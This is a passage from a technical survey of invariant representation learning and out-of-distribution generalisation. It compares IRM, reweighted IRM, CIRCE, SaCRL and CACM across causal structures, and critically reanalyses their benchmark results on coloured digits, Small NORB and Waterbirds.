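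For the confounded descendant structure, Wang and Veitch give the example of a model that predicts a disease from many medical tests. Some tests reflect causes of the disease and others its effects. Patient demographics are associated with both, in ways that differ between hospitals. Here X_inv consists of the label's direct causes and is the middle of the chain, so the constraint is Y ⊥ E | φ.

Wang and Veitch state that every counterfactually invariant representation satisfies the constraint for its causal structure. This is correct for the first two structures but too broad for the confounded descendant, where φ must also keep whatever in X_inv helps to predict the label. For example, a constant representation is counterfactually invariant, but it satisfies Y ⊥ E | φ only if all domains have the same label rate. The best counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the constraint, so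 their recommendation still holds.

Without spurious factors, the three structures reduce to simpler shifts. The anti-causal structure becomes label shift, the confounded descendant becomes covariate shift, and the confounded outcome becomes concept shift, where P(X) stays fixed while P(Y | X) can change.

### The same feature under each structure

A small example shows how the constraints differ. Let X_inv be a single feature, the shape of a digit, with values 0 and 1. In the first domain, the two shapes are equally common, as are the two labels, and shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. The second domain depends on the causal structure.

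In the anti-causal case, nature draws the label first and then a shape that agrees with it 75% of the time. If the share of label 1 falls from 50% to 20%, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | shape = 1) = (0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

The probability has changed from 0.75, although the mechanism that produces shapes has not changed. In the confounded-descendant structure, the shape is generated first, and the share of shape 1 falls from 50% to 20%. In the confounded-outcome structure, the shapes stay equally common, but a change in U lowers the chance of label 1 from 75% to 50% for shape 1 and from 25% to 10% for shape 0.

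| Structure | Share with shape 1 | Share with shape 1 among label 1 | Share with label 1 among shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | 50% → 35% | 75% → 75% | 75% → 43% |
| Confounded outcome | 50% → 50% | 75% → 83% | 75% → 50% |
| Confounded descendant | 50% → 20% | 75% → 43% | 75% → 75% |

Only one quantity stays fixed in each row, and the matching constraint holds that quantity equal. Either of the other two constraints would penalise the model for using shape, the feature it should rely on.

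### Why ideal augmentation fits every structure

With ideal data augmentation, which covers every value of Z, requiring φ(x) = φ(t(x)) is the same as requiring counterfactual invariance. We then don't have to choose a constraint based on the direction of the causal arrows, because this requirement applies to pairs of inputs and does not depend on how labels or features are distributed.

Adding the altered copies to the training data only breaks the association between Z and the label, which is not enough if part of the input depends on both. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an actor who tends to appear in good comedies but bad films of other genres. If a model predicts a film's rating from a review, the actor's name would still help predict the rating even after the genre was changed at random.

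### Why IRM needs reweighted labels in anti-causal problems

In the confounded descendant structure, P(Y | X_inv) is the same in every domain, so a single classifier is optimal in all of them, as IRM requires. In the anti-causal example, the best classifier changes between domains. When shape is 1, the best guess is label 1 in the first domain but label 0 in the second, where the probability of label 1 is only 43%. IRM would therefore reject shape. The problem is worse in the confounded outcome structure, because U can change the relation between X_inv and the label in any way.

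Wang and Veitch adapt IRM to anti-causal problems by giving each example the weight P₀(y)/P_e(y), where P₀ is one label distribution chosen for all domains. With P₀ set to 50%, examples with label 1 in the second domain get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The share of label 1 among digits with shape 1 is then

(0.15 × 2.5) / (0.15 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.625) = 0.75

as in the first domain. This works for any P₀ because P(φ | Y) is the same in every domain. Once the label distributions match too, so do the joint distributions of φ and Y.

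Researchers often balance labels in this way when they use IRM, and Wang and Veitch say that researchers frequently don't document it. Balancing changes the causal structure that the method assumes, even though it looks like a harmless aid to training. In a confounded-descendant structure, it damages an already stable relation.

An experiment on the two-bit version of the coloured digits demonstrates both effects. Shape again agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees between 80% and 95% of the time in four training domains but only 10% in the test domain. In the anti-causal version, the share of label 1 varies from 10% to 90% across the training domains. IRM learned to predict label 1 only when both shape and colour indicated it, which implies a test accuracy of 42.5%. With reweighted labels, it predicted the label indicated by shape and reached the optimal 75%.

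In the confounded-descendant version, the frequency of each shape varies instead. Ordinary IRM relied on shape and reached 75% accuracy. The reweighted version gave both labels a probability of 50% for every input, because balancing the labels lowers the agreement between shape and label from 75% in every domain to 61% in two domains and 72% in the other two. This leaves neither bit with a stable relation to the label.

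The experiment isolates the role of the graph, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is in real data. Wang and Veitch generated both structures themselves, used extreme label rates, and avoided noise levels at which the practical version of IRM fails for other reasons.

### Are coloured digits anti-causal?

Coloured digits, the standard demonstration of IRM, seem closer to a confounded descendant in Wang and Veitch's classification, although Wang and Veitch describe them as anti-causal. A program sets the final label from the digit, with random flips, and then sets the colour from that label. The final label therefore causes the colour but not the shape, which is the invariant part.

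Part of the disagreement is about wording. Ahuja and colleagues say that the dataset contains anti-causal variables, which is accurate for colour. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* calls the whole structure anti-causal because the label determines the colour. The causal direction is less clear for handwritten digits without the added labels and colours. *Invariant Risk Minimization* includes a dialogue in which one speaker argues that the writer's intention causes the image, and the other argues that annotators produce the label by looking at the image.

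The standard dataset cannot distinguish the three constraints, because its domains have the same mix of digits and the same label rate. In both training domains, the labels are balanced and half the digits have shape 1. Shape 1 appears in 75% of examples with label 1, and label 1 appears in 75% of examples with shape 1. Shape therefore satisfies all three constraints. Wang and Veitch acknowledge in their appendix that either graph can explain the balanced two-bit data, and that IRM and its reweighted version then give the same answer. Reweighting becomes critical only after they vary the label rates.

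Colour also satisfies φ ⊥ E, because half of the images are red in every domain. But its agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80% across domains, so it violates the other two constraints. IRM's success on this dataset is consistent with either φ ⊥ E | Y or Y ⊥ E | φ being the right constraint. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) similarly noted that methods that match features within each class could in principle solve the task equally well.

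An experimenter could separate the two structures by varying the label rate in two ways. Discarding images by their final label would keep P(shape | Y) fixed, as in an anti-causal problem. If the experimenter instead discarded digits before the program assigned labels, P(Y | shape) would stay fixed, as in a confounded descendant.

### When invariance brings robustness

A model can ignore every spurious factor and still predict badly in a new domain. Of the three structures, only the confounded descendant rules this out in general. Under that structure, P(Y | X_inv) is the same in every domain, so with enough data, the best predictor based on X_inv in training is also the best one based on X_inv in a new domain.

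In anti-causal problems, the label rate can still cause errors. Wang and Veitch show that a predictor trained on an invariant representation in domain e has the following expected loss in a new domain e′:

E_e[ (P_e′(Y) / P_e(Y)) · loss ]

The loss can grow by a factor of at most the largest ratio of new to old label frequencies, and it can reach that maximum. Suppose a model uses only shape and is trained on data where 20% of labels are 1. Only 43% of the digits with shape 1 have label 1, so the model does best by predicting 0 for every digit, with an error rate of 20%. In a domain where half the labels are 1, its error rate is 50%, the full 2.5-fold increase. A model that always predicted the label matching the shape would have an error rate of 25% in both domains.

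Wang and Veitch expect invariance to help in most anti-causal problems because label rates seem to change only moderately in practice. They give no measurements to support this, and the assumption is safer for some problems than others. Disease prevalence, for example, can differ greatly between a screening programme and a specialist clinic.

For the confounded outcome, invariance guarantees nothing without further assumptions. U can reverse the relation between X_inv and the label in a new domain, so a predictor that has removed all influence of Z may still be wrong most of the time. Veitch and colleagues found an exception in which U only adds to the label:

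Y = g(X_inv) + h(U) + noise

If the association between Z and the label is purely spurious and the distribution of the label doesn't change, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best one in the new domain. This result would not hold if U and X_inv interacted. In the review example, the absence of an interaction would require generous readers to raise the scores of good and bad reviews by the same amount.

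### Satisfying a constraint without invariance

Counterfactual invariance implies these constraints, but a model can satisfy them without being counterfactually invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how large this gap can be. Suppose lighting varies at random, and brighter light changes a model's output from 0 to 1 for half of all patients and from 1 to 0 for the other half. Half the outputs are 1 under either lighting, so output and lighting are independent, even though changing the light would change every patient's result. A model that ignored lighting could produce the same data.

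Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence constraints limits how often a non-constant predictor's output would change if Z changed. Their result is for a recorded Z, and a constraint based only on domain labels uses even less information about Z. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that independence constraints don't guarantee invariance to changes in Z, but regard them as the closest available substitute when there are no counterfactual examples.

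Fawkes and Evans also question whether useful invariant features exist. They prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. When Z is lighting, which affects every pixel of a retinal photograph, this would seem to rule out any useful invariant feature.

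The theorem still allows exceptions. Photographs may be one, since damaged vessels can remain recognisable over a range of brightness. Approximate invariance may also be enough in practice. But X_inv is an assumption about the problem, and neither its definition nor a low training penalty shows that it contains anything useful.

### Explanations after the fact

Wang and Veitch support their recommendations with other researchers' published benchmark results. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* reports that methods enforcing φ ⊥ E | Y consistently improved on methods enforcing φ ⊥ E. Wang and Veitch attribute this to the benchmarks being made up of anti-causal problems. They also interpret the learned augmentation that did well in the study by Wiles and colleagues as a way of enforcing φ ⊥ E | Y.

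Both explanations are plausible, but Wang and Veitch knew the results when they classified the datasets, and they did not test alternatives. Learned augmentation also supplies images of rare combinations, which could help regardless of the causal graph. A stronger test would classify each problem in advance and then compare all three constraints on it.

Veitch and colleagues ran a similar test in 2021, though with a recorded Z. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on product reviews and compared two penalties. One matched the distribution of predictions across values of Z, and the other did so within each class. In an artificial anti-causal task, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about Z. Swapping these words changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the within-class penalty and 2.8% with the best setting of the other penalty, which also lowered accuracy.

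In tasks with natural text, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the most robust predictions in both the causal and the anti-causal direction. The mismatched penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was without a penalty. These results support using the causal graph to choose a constraint, but they don't test constraints that rely on domain labels.

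### Later tests with unrecorded factors

Jiang and Veitch built ACTIR, a method for anti-causal problems. It learns a predictor g that is the same in every domain and features h that supply a separate correction for each domain. If g uses only X_inv and h uses only the part of the input that Z affects, the anti-causal graph implies g ⊥ h | Y. ACTIR penalises violations of a weaker condition that is easier to compute.

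The table gives test accuracy in percent. The artificial data and coloured digits had the same label rates in every domain. VLCS contains photographs from four collections. The last two columns are averages over the held-out domains.

| Method | Artificial data | Coloured digits | Camelyon17 | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 28.2 | 70.8 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 60.0 | 71.6 | 78.3 | 75.6 |
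| ACTIR | 74.8 | 70.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 76.5 |

IRM matched ACTIR on the artificial data, as expected when label rates do not vary. ACTIR's lead on Camelyon17 is encouraging, but its average gains over ERM on PACS and VLCS are under one point. Jiang and Veitch resampled the PACS images to equalise label rates, and ACTIR still did worse than ERM when sketches were the unseen domain. Of these datasets, they let label rates differ only on VLCS. The comparison also includes no method that directly enforces φ ⊥ E or φ ⊥ E | Y, so it cannot show that choosing the matching constraint caused the gains.

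*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) is sometimes relevant to anti-causal problems because the label has no causal parent in its version of coloured digits. It reports that IRM did no better than ERM on these digits, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. But the domains differed in their colours, so the result does not isolate the effect of changing label rates.

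Later theoretical work supports comparing features within each class. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) finds that how well a model generalises under label shift depends mainly on how much its representation reveals about the domain once the label is known. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) bases its method on the condition φ ⊥ E | Y, for problems where the label and domain both cause the input.

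*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) provides the most direct recent test. Its method, SaCRL, measures how strongly a representation violates each of the three constraints and gives the most weight to the constraint that is violated least. On artificial data with 5,000 examples, SaCRL identified the true structure in at least 95% of runs.

On coloured digits, SaCRL selected the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs. This does not show that the dataset is anti-causal, since shape satisfies all three constraints. SaCRL's accuracy was only 45.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the penalty's strength was tuned on the test domain. IRM scored 21.3%. CIRCE, which enforces the supposedly correct constraint φ ⊥ E | Y, scored 10.3%, about what a model would get by predicting from colour alone.

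Results on ordinary photographs and artwork also give little support to the predictions. Wang and Veitch regard many benchmark tasks as anti-causal, which would favour CIRCE over IRM. The table shows average accuracy (%) with a frozen feature extractor.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| CIRCE | 61.4 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
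| SaCRL | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

CIRCE did not beat IRM or ERM on any of the three datasets. SaCRL did better than all three methods, but it also gives extra weight to the domains with the highest losses, so its advantage may not come from choosing the right constraint.

SaCRL's choices on PACS are hard to interpret causally. It selected φ ⊥ E | Y when paintings or sketches were the unseen domain, and Y ⊥ E | φ when photographs or cartoons were. The task and the labelling process were the same each time, so the causal direction should not depend on which domain is left out. In all four cases, statistical tests also rejected an exact fit to each of the three constraints.

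## Choosing the constraint from how an attribute is related to the label

Wang and Veitch derive constraints that use only domain labels. Kaur and colleagues show that when a dataset also records an attribute, the constraint to impose depends on why that attribute is associated with the label. Several attributes in one dataset can be associated with the label for different reasons, so a model may need more than one constraint. In a set of coloured and rotated digits, for example, the colour may depend on the label while the angle depends only on the domain.

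### The canonical graph

The framework starts from a "canonical" graph, which covers several common ways for shifts to arise:

Y ← X_c → X ← A

*OoD-Bench* uses the same graph, with spurious factors Z where this one has attributes A. X_c again stands for the features that cause the label, such as the shape of a digit. Nobody observes X_c directly, and some attributes may not be recorded. The domain E counts as a special attribute that can influence the others.

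The graph does not specify how A and Y are related, except that an attribute cannot cause the label. Kaur and colleagues also assume that P(Y | X_c) is the same in every domain, while P(A | Y) can change. In the simplest version, label frequencies are also the same in every domain.

The goal is to find the predictor with the lowest loss among those that are risk-invariant, meaning that their average loss is the same under every distribution the graph allows. Kaur and colleagues prove that a risk-invariant predictor must satisfy every independence that X_c satisfies. This is because the loss of a representation with extra information about A depends on the association between A and the label, which can change.

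Satisfying these constraints is necessary but not sufficient, partly because a constraint on recorded attributes does nothing about unrecorded ones.

### Four relations, one path at a time

Every version of the graph contains the path X_c → X ← A. The input X is a collider on this path and the constraints never condition on it, so the path is blocked. Any dependence between X_c and A must therefore come through the label, or through the domain if the causal features differ between domains.

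An attribute is **independent** when it has no connection to the label, as when each domain shows digits at a different angle. The only path between X_c and A is blocked, and conditioning on Y doesn't open one because Y is not a collider here. Both φ ⊥ A and φ ⊥ A | Y are therefore valid constraints.

In the **causal** case, the label causes the attribute, as in the coloured digits, where a program picks the colour from the label. This adds the path X_c → Y → A, which makes X_c and A dependent unless we condition on Y. In the domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, shape 1 appears in 70% of the images with the colour usually given to label 1 and in 30% of the others. Among images with label 1, shape 1 appears in 75% regardless of colour. So the valid constraint is φ ⊥ A | Y.

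In the **confounded** case, a hidden common cause C affects both the label Y and the attribute A, which adds the path X_c → Y ← C → A. Y is a collider on this path, so X_c and A are independent unless we condition on Y. The valid constraint is therefore φ ⊥ A.

Two coins are enough to check this. Let X_c and C be fair coins, let Y be 1 if either of them is 1, and let A equal C. X_c and A are then independent. But there are three equally likely ways to get Y = 1:

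| X_c | C | A | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Among examples with Y = 1, the chance that X_c = 1 is 1/2 if A = 1, and 1 if A = 0. A penalty for violating φ ⊥ A | Y would therefore push the model away from X_c, the feature it should use.

The same penalty would allow a bad feature. Suppose φ is 1 whenever X_c or A is 1. In training this φ always equals the label, so it never varies within a class and satisfies φ ⊥ A | Y. In a new domain where A is the opposite of C, φ is wrong whenever X_c = 0, which is half the time. A model that predicts the value of X_c is wrong 25% of the time in both domains. The constraint φ ⊥ A would have ruled out this feature, because φ is always 1 when A = 1 but only half the time when A = 0.

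**Selected.** The label and the attribute both affect whether an example enters the dataset (S = 1), so the path between X_c and A is X_c → Y → S ← A. Every example in the dataset has S = 1, so the data are conditioned on S. Because S is a collider, this opens the path. Conditioning on Y blocks it, so the valid constraint is φ ⊥ A | Y.

Selection can also break the assumption that P(Y | X_c) is fixed. Suppose 75% of examples with a certain shape have label 1, and selection keeps every example with label 1 but only half of those with label 0. The share with label 1 then rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.125) ≈ 86%. For this case, a footnote in the paper therefore requires that either X_c determine the label completely or the noise in the label be independent of whatever drives selection.

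| Relation | Link between label and attribute | φ ⊥ A | φ ⊥ A given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Valid | Valid |
| Causal | Y → A | Invalid | Valid |
| Confounded | Y ← C → A | Valid | Invalid |
| Selected | Y → S ← A, with S fixed | Invalid | Valid |

### When the causal features differ between domains

The distribution of X_c often differs between domains, though the table assumes it does not. Kaur and colleagues give the example of X-rays from two hospitals, one of which has more female patients. The domain E is then associated with X_c as well as with A, which creates another path from X_c to A through E. Conditioning on E blocks this path, but conditioning on Y does not. Each valid constraint in the table therefore has to be imposed within domains: φ ⊥ A | E for a confounded attribute, φ ⊥ A | Y, E for a causal or selected one, and either for an independent one.

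In photographs of toy trucks, size might be a causal feature and lighting an attribute. Suppose 80% of the trucks are large and 90% of the photographs are bright in one domain, while 20% of the trucks are large and 50% of the photographs are bright in another. Size and lighting are unrelated within each domain, but if we pool equal numbers from both, 59% of the brightly lit trucks are large, compared with 30% of the dimly lit ones. All of these images have the label "truck", so a penalty that conditions only on the label would discourage the model from using size.

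Kaur and colleagues recommend conditioning on the domain whenever there is doubt, although each comparison then uses fewer examples. Conditioning on the domain is impossible if the attribute has only one value in each domain, as when all the digits in a domain have the same angle, because no domain then contains examples with different values to compare.

### The theorem against fixed constraints

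Neither constraint in the table is valid in all four rows, even when conditioned on the domain. Kaur and colleagues state a theorem that for any single independence constraint on the representation, there is a relation between attribute and label, and a dataset with that relation, for which the resulting predictor cannot be risk-invariant. This holds even for datasets with one attribute. They offer the theorem as an explanation for the uneven benchmark results of OoD-Bench and of Wiles and colleagues.

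The proof combines the two earlier results. If X_c satisfies a constraint under one relation, we can choose another relation under which X_c violates that constraint and satisfies a different one. The new constraint is then necessary for risk invariance, but enforcing only the original one does not ensure that the new one holds. A constant predictor is a trivial exception, since it satisfies every constraint and has the same loss everywhere if label frequencies do not change.

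The conflict in the theorem comes entirely from confounded attributes, because the other three relations share the constraint φ ⊥ A | Y, E. The theorem also depends on X_c causing the label. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues reverse that arrow and find that conditioning on the label is then valid for all four relations, because Y is never a collider between X_c and A. This argument gives no reason to switch constraints in an anti-causal problem, such as detecting a disease from the signs it causes.

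Kaur and colleagues assume that P(Y | X_c) is the same in every domain, which is what Y ⊥ E | X_c means. The causal features therefore satisfy IRM's constraint, Y ⊥ E | φ, under all four relations. Kaur and colleagues still include this constraint among the fixed constraints that cannot work on every dataset, but their derivation does not rule it out, because the derivation considers only independence between X_c and the attributes.

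IRM's constraint can still be too weak to help, because a constraint that X_c satisfies is useful only if the spurious features violate it. Under covariate shift, the whole input already satisfies IRM's constraint, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out, so IRM has no advantage over ERM. Rotation is close to this case.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that don't rely on a single independence constraint, such as GroupDRO, data augmentation, pretraining and weight averaging. It doesn't determine how much a wrong constraint reduces accuracy, which has to be measured experimentally.

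*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* makes a related point about constraints on the domain. It argues that a representation can satisfy the right constraint and stay predictive, but must discard predictive information to satisfy a wrong one. This reasoning can fail for constraints based on attributes. In the coins example, the bad feature satisfies the wrong constraint and predicts every training label correctly.

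### The CACM algorithm

Kaur and colleagues' own method, causally adaptive constraint minimisation (CACM), picks its constraints separately for each dataset. It works in two phases.

In the first phase, the user states how each attribute is related to the label, and the algorithm looks up the matching constraint. If the data do not fit the canonical graph, the user supplies a full causal graph instead. For each observed variable V, the algorithm then checks whether X_c and V are d-separated. If they are, it requires them to be independent. If not, it searches for a set of other observed variables, possibly including Y, that d-separates them, and if it finds one, it requires X_c and V to be independent conditional on that set.

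In the second phase, CACM adds a penalty to the ERM loss for each constraint, using MMD to compare distributions of features. For a causal attribute, the penalty is

Σₑ Σ_y Σ_{i<j} MMD(φ given aᵢ, y, e; φ given aⱼ, y, e)

It compares examples that share a domain and a label but differ in the attribute. The coloured digits have two training domains and two labels, which makes four comparisons between the two colours. Some of these comparisons use few images. In a batch with 64 images per domain, about 32 have each label, and in the domain with 90% agreement only about three of those 32 have the less common colour.

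For an independent attribute, CACM compares whole domains if domain labels exist. For example, one hospital's slides may have many similar shades of stain, and it would be wasteful to treat each shade as a separate value. The total penalty is the weighted sum of the penalties for each attribute, and each attribute has its own weight.

CACM is available in DoWhy, an open-source library for causal inference. According to PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_prediction.algorithms package*, users pass in the type of each attribute and can set a separate penalty weight for each relation. The implementation conditions on the domain by default.

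The method depends on users naming the right relation, since data alone often cannot settle it. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is much easier than drawing a full graph, and classify attributes in several public datasets:

| Dataset | Attribute | Relation to the label |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW (satellite images) | Year | Independent |
| FMoW | Region | Confounded |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Hospital | Independent |
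| Waterbirds | Background | Causal |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Negation words | Causal |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Demographic group | Confounded |

The relationship between attribute and label is clear in datasets such as Waterbirds, where each bird was pasted onto a background chosen according to its label, so the label caused the background. It is harder to determine for the region of a satellite image. Kaur and colleagues call region confounded because some regions are over-represented for certain labels, which they attribute to ease of data collection. They reject selection on the grounds that nobody chose images by their label. Another reader could see uneven collection as a form of selection, and would then impose the opposite constraint.

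People read each comment and label it as toxic or not. If the mention of a group influences their judgement, that attribute causes the label, which the canonical graph rules out.

### Results on digits, toys and birds

Kaur and colleagues tested CACM against ERM and 14 other methods on three image collections. Each has a version with a causal attribute and a version with both a causal and an independent attribute. The digit and toy collections also have a version with only an independent attribute.

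The digits are rotated by 15° in one training domain, 60° in the other, and 90° in the test domain. Their colours and labels are assigned as in the original coloured digits. Small NORB contains photographs of toys in five categories. Its causal attribute is lighting, which is strongly associated with the category in training but not in the test, and its independent attribute is azimuth, the horizontal angle of view. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds appear on a matching background of land or water. For the version with two attributes, Kaur and colleagues darkened half of the training images and added rain to all the test images.

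The table gives accuracy in percent, which for Waterbirds is the accuracy in the worst group. IB-IRM is IRM with an added penalty on the amount of information in the representation. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples, and MLDG simulates a change of domain during training.

| Data | Shifting attributes | ERM | Best other method | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Colour | 30.9 | 50.0 (IRM) | 70.4 |
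| Digits | Rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 (CORAL) | 62.4 |
| Digits | Both | 25.2 | 49.3 (IB-IRM) | 54.1 |
| Small NORB | Lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 (IRM) | 85.4 |
| Small NORB | Azimuth | 78.6 | 80.4 (Mixup) | 80.5 |
| Small NORB | Both | 64.0 | 64.2 (MLDG) | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 66.0 | 78.5 (DANN) | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds | Background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 (Mixup) | 70.5 |

CACM made large gains only on data with a causal attribute. With only an independent attribute, it beat ERM by 0.5 points on the digits and 1.9 on the toys, and another method matched or nearly matched it each time. Some of CACM's scores were low even where it clearly led. On digits with both shifts it scored 54.1%, about four points better than guessing, while a model that relied on shape could in principle reach 75%.

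The independent shifts also help check how much of a difference between methods comes from the constraint. Under rotation, CACM, MMD, CORAL and DANN all enforce φ ⊥ E with the same information, and they scored between 61.9% and 62.5%. Under the azimuth shift, CACM and MMD again share a constraint, but CACM scored 80.5% and MMD 76.7%, a gap that must come from tuning or chance.

It is also doubtful whether φ ⊥ E was the right constraint for azimuth. Kaur and colleagues say that the small NORB domains contain different toys, so the causal features differ between domains. By their analysis, X_c then violates φ ⊥ E.

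The results for Waterbirds with one attribute fit the theory even less well. Here the domains are the backgrounds, so conditional MMD enforces the same constraint as CACM, φ ⊥ A | Y, but it scored 77.0%, 7.5 points below CACM. Conditional MMD beat plain MMD, which scored 68.1%, as the theory predicts for a causal attribute. But among the adversarial methods, CDANN, which enforces the correct constraint, scored 69.9%, below the 78.5% for DANN, which enforces the wrong one.

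### Right and wrong constraints

A better test changes the constraint and keeps everything else the same. Kaur and colleagues did this for the lighting shift in small NORB:

| Constraint | Valid for this dataset | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 65.5 |
| φ ⊥ A | No | 72.7 |
| φ ⊥ A given E | No | 76.2 |
| φ ⊥ A given Y | No | 79.7 |
| φ ⊥ A given Y and E | Yes | 85.4 |

The right constraint beat the next best by 5.7 points and the worst by 12.7. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the graph matters, because all four constrained models had the same attribute labels and the same kind of penalty. The third constraint fails only because the domains contain different toys. On the coloured digits, whose domains have the same mix of shapes, conditioning on the domain as well as the label made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

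All three wrong constraints beat ERM by at least seven points, so Kaur and colleagues' claim that incorrect constraints hurt generalisation is true only in comparison with the right constraint. The wrong constraints were riskier, though. Accuracy under φ ⊥ A | E fell below 40% when the penalty weight increased, while the right constraint gave stable results at weights of 1, 10 and 100. An engineer without test data would find such a sensitive method hard to tune.

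In the version with both shifts, swapping the constraints on lighting and azimuth lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%, about one point above ERM.

These image experiments cover only causal and independent attributes. The evidence for confounded and selected attributes comes from artificial data with two numbers per example: X_c, which determines the label through a series of intervals, and the attribute, which has a simpler, linear relation to the label. As the theory predicts, φ ⊥ A | Y, E gave better test accuracy than φ ⊥ A | E when the attribute was causal or selected, and worse accuracy when it was confounded.

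However, the confounded version does not quite match the theory, which assumes that P(Y | X_c) stays fixed. The hidden common cause raises about 22% of the labels by one in training but none in the test, so P(Y | X_c) changes.

### How much of the gain comes from attribute labels

CACM receives the colour of each digit and the lighting of each toy, while the other methods receive only domain labels. To test whether this explains CACM's lead, Kaur and colleagues redefined the domains so that the attributes determine them.

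On the artificial data with a causal attribute, the change helped some methods and harmed others. The best method scored 79.9% before the change and 75.0% after, compared with 89.3% for CACM. On Waterbirds with weather effects, ERM rose from 37.0% to 43.0% and MMD from 45.2% to 53.3%, but Mixup fell from 64.7% to 50.3%. DANN had the best score with the new domains, 57.7%.

The paper's table for this second test lists CACM at 84.5%, which is its score on Waterbirds without weather effects. Its score with weather effects is 70.5% in the main results. Using that score, CACM leads the best method with the new domains by 12.8 points and the best with the old ones by 5.8, rather than by the 20 or more points implied by the table.

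This ablation supports the claim that attribute labels alone do not close the gap, but it omits the digits and small NORB, where CACM had its largest leads. Regrouping the data is also not always the best use of an attribute. GroupDRO needs groups defined by both label and attribute to penalise reliance on colour, whereas converting the images to greyscale prevents a network from relying on colour at all. The greyscale model in the *Invariant Risk Minimization* experiments reached 73.0%, higher than CACM's 70.4%.

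For Waterbirds, GroupDRO received the four combinations of bird and background as groups, and scored 70.4% without weather effects. But other ways of correcting for the background can do better than CACM. In the study by Yang and colleagues, retraining the classifier on balanced data with DFR reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy without attribute labels. The two studies differ in their training and selection procedures, so the comparison is only rough.

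All the image datasets are artificial or partly artificial, and their creators designed the shifts to follow the graph. Results on these datasets show that the right constraint can help when the graph is known to be correct, but not how often an engineer would identify that constraint in practice. Kaur and colleagues also selected models using data from the test distribution. For digits and toys, they limited this by training every model for a fixed number of steps, but for Waterbirds they also used such data to decide when to stop training.

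### Why VREx scored 30% in one study and 56% in another

On coloured digits, Kaur and colleagues report 30.3% for VREx, about the same as ERM, while *OoD-Bench* reports 56.3%. Both studies used a two-layer network, selected models on test-domain data and followed DomainBed's tuning procedure, and Kaur and colleagues built on the OoD-Bench code. The two ERM scores are within a point of each other, so the data are unlikely to be the cause of the gap in VREx scores.

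The most likely reason is that the two studies used different ranges of penalty weights. Kaur and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, as well as 0.01. OoD-Bench drew weights evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000, so about half of its trials used a weight above 100. In the earlier simplified calculation for VREx, the objective favoured shape over colour only at weights above 80. That calculation used error rates, so the threshold for a real network will differ, but it suggests that most of the values Kaur and colleagues tried were too small.

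Other researchers have used much larger weights. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which introduced VREx, searched weights from 100 to 1,000,000 on variants of the coloured digits, so its smallest weight equals Kaur and colleagues' largest weight. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) searched weights from 10 to 100,000 for IRM and for a combination of IRM and VREx.

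IRM's scores fit the same explanation. Its weights had the same upper limits in the two studies, and it scored 50.0% with the narrow range and 60.2% with the wide one. Neither study discusses the discrepancy, so the explanation is an inference. Rerunning Kaur and colleagues' code with larger weights would test it.

The MMD results are a reason for caution about the gap between the two VREx results. MMD scored 29.7% in one study and 50.7% in the other. Differences in tuning may have mattered, since Kaur and colleagues searched up to a larger weight for MMD than OoD-Bench did and also varied the width of the kernel. But 50.7% is also about what a model would score by guessing. A model that follows colour scores far below 50%, so selection on test data can favour a model that has learned nothing. About 20 of the 26 points between the two VREx results could therefore come from abandoning colour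 without learning much about shape.

Accuracy also depends on the network from which training starts. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested nine methods on coloured digits after different amounts of ERM training. Starting from an ERM-trained network instead of a random one raised VREx's accuracy from 53.1% to 69.3% and IRM's from 54.0% to 68.9%. But too much ERM training could lower accuracy by more than 20 points, and the right amount varied between methods.

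They also started six methods, including VREx, from a network that already relied on shape, and used the largest penalty weight in each method's search range. The networks still shifted back towards relying on colour during training. A large weight may be necessary for VREx to work on this dataset, but it is not enough to keep the model relying on shape.

CACM leads VREx by 40 points on coloured digits in Kaur and colleagues' comparison, but by less than two points when compared with other VREx results. The original VREx experiments reached 68.7% and Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou reached 69.3%, against CACM's 70.4%. VREx also needs no colour labels. All three results relied on test data for tuning, so none shows how well the methods would do without it. When *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* selected models on held-out training data instead, VREx averaged 52.1% over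 the three digit domains and ERM averaged 52.0%.

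## Which predictors stay stable when the causal graph is known

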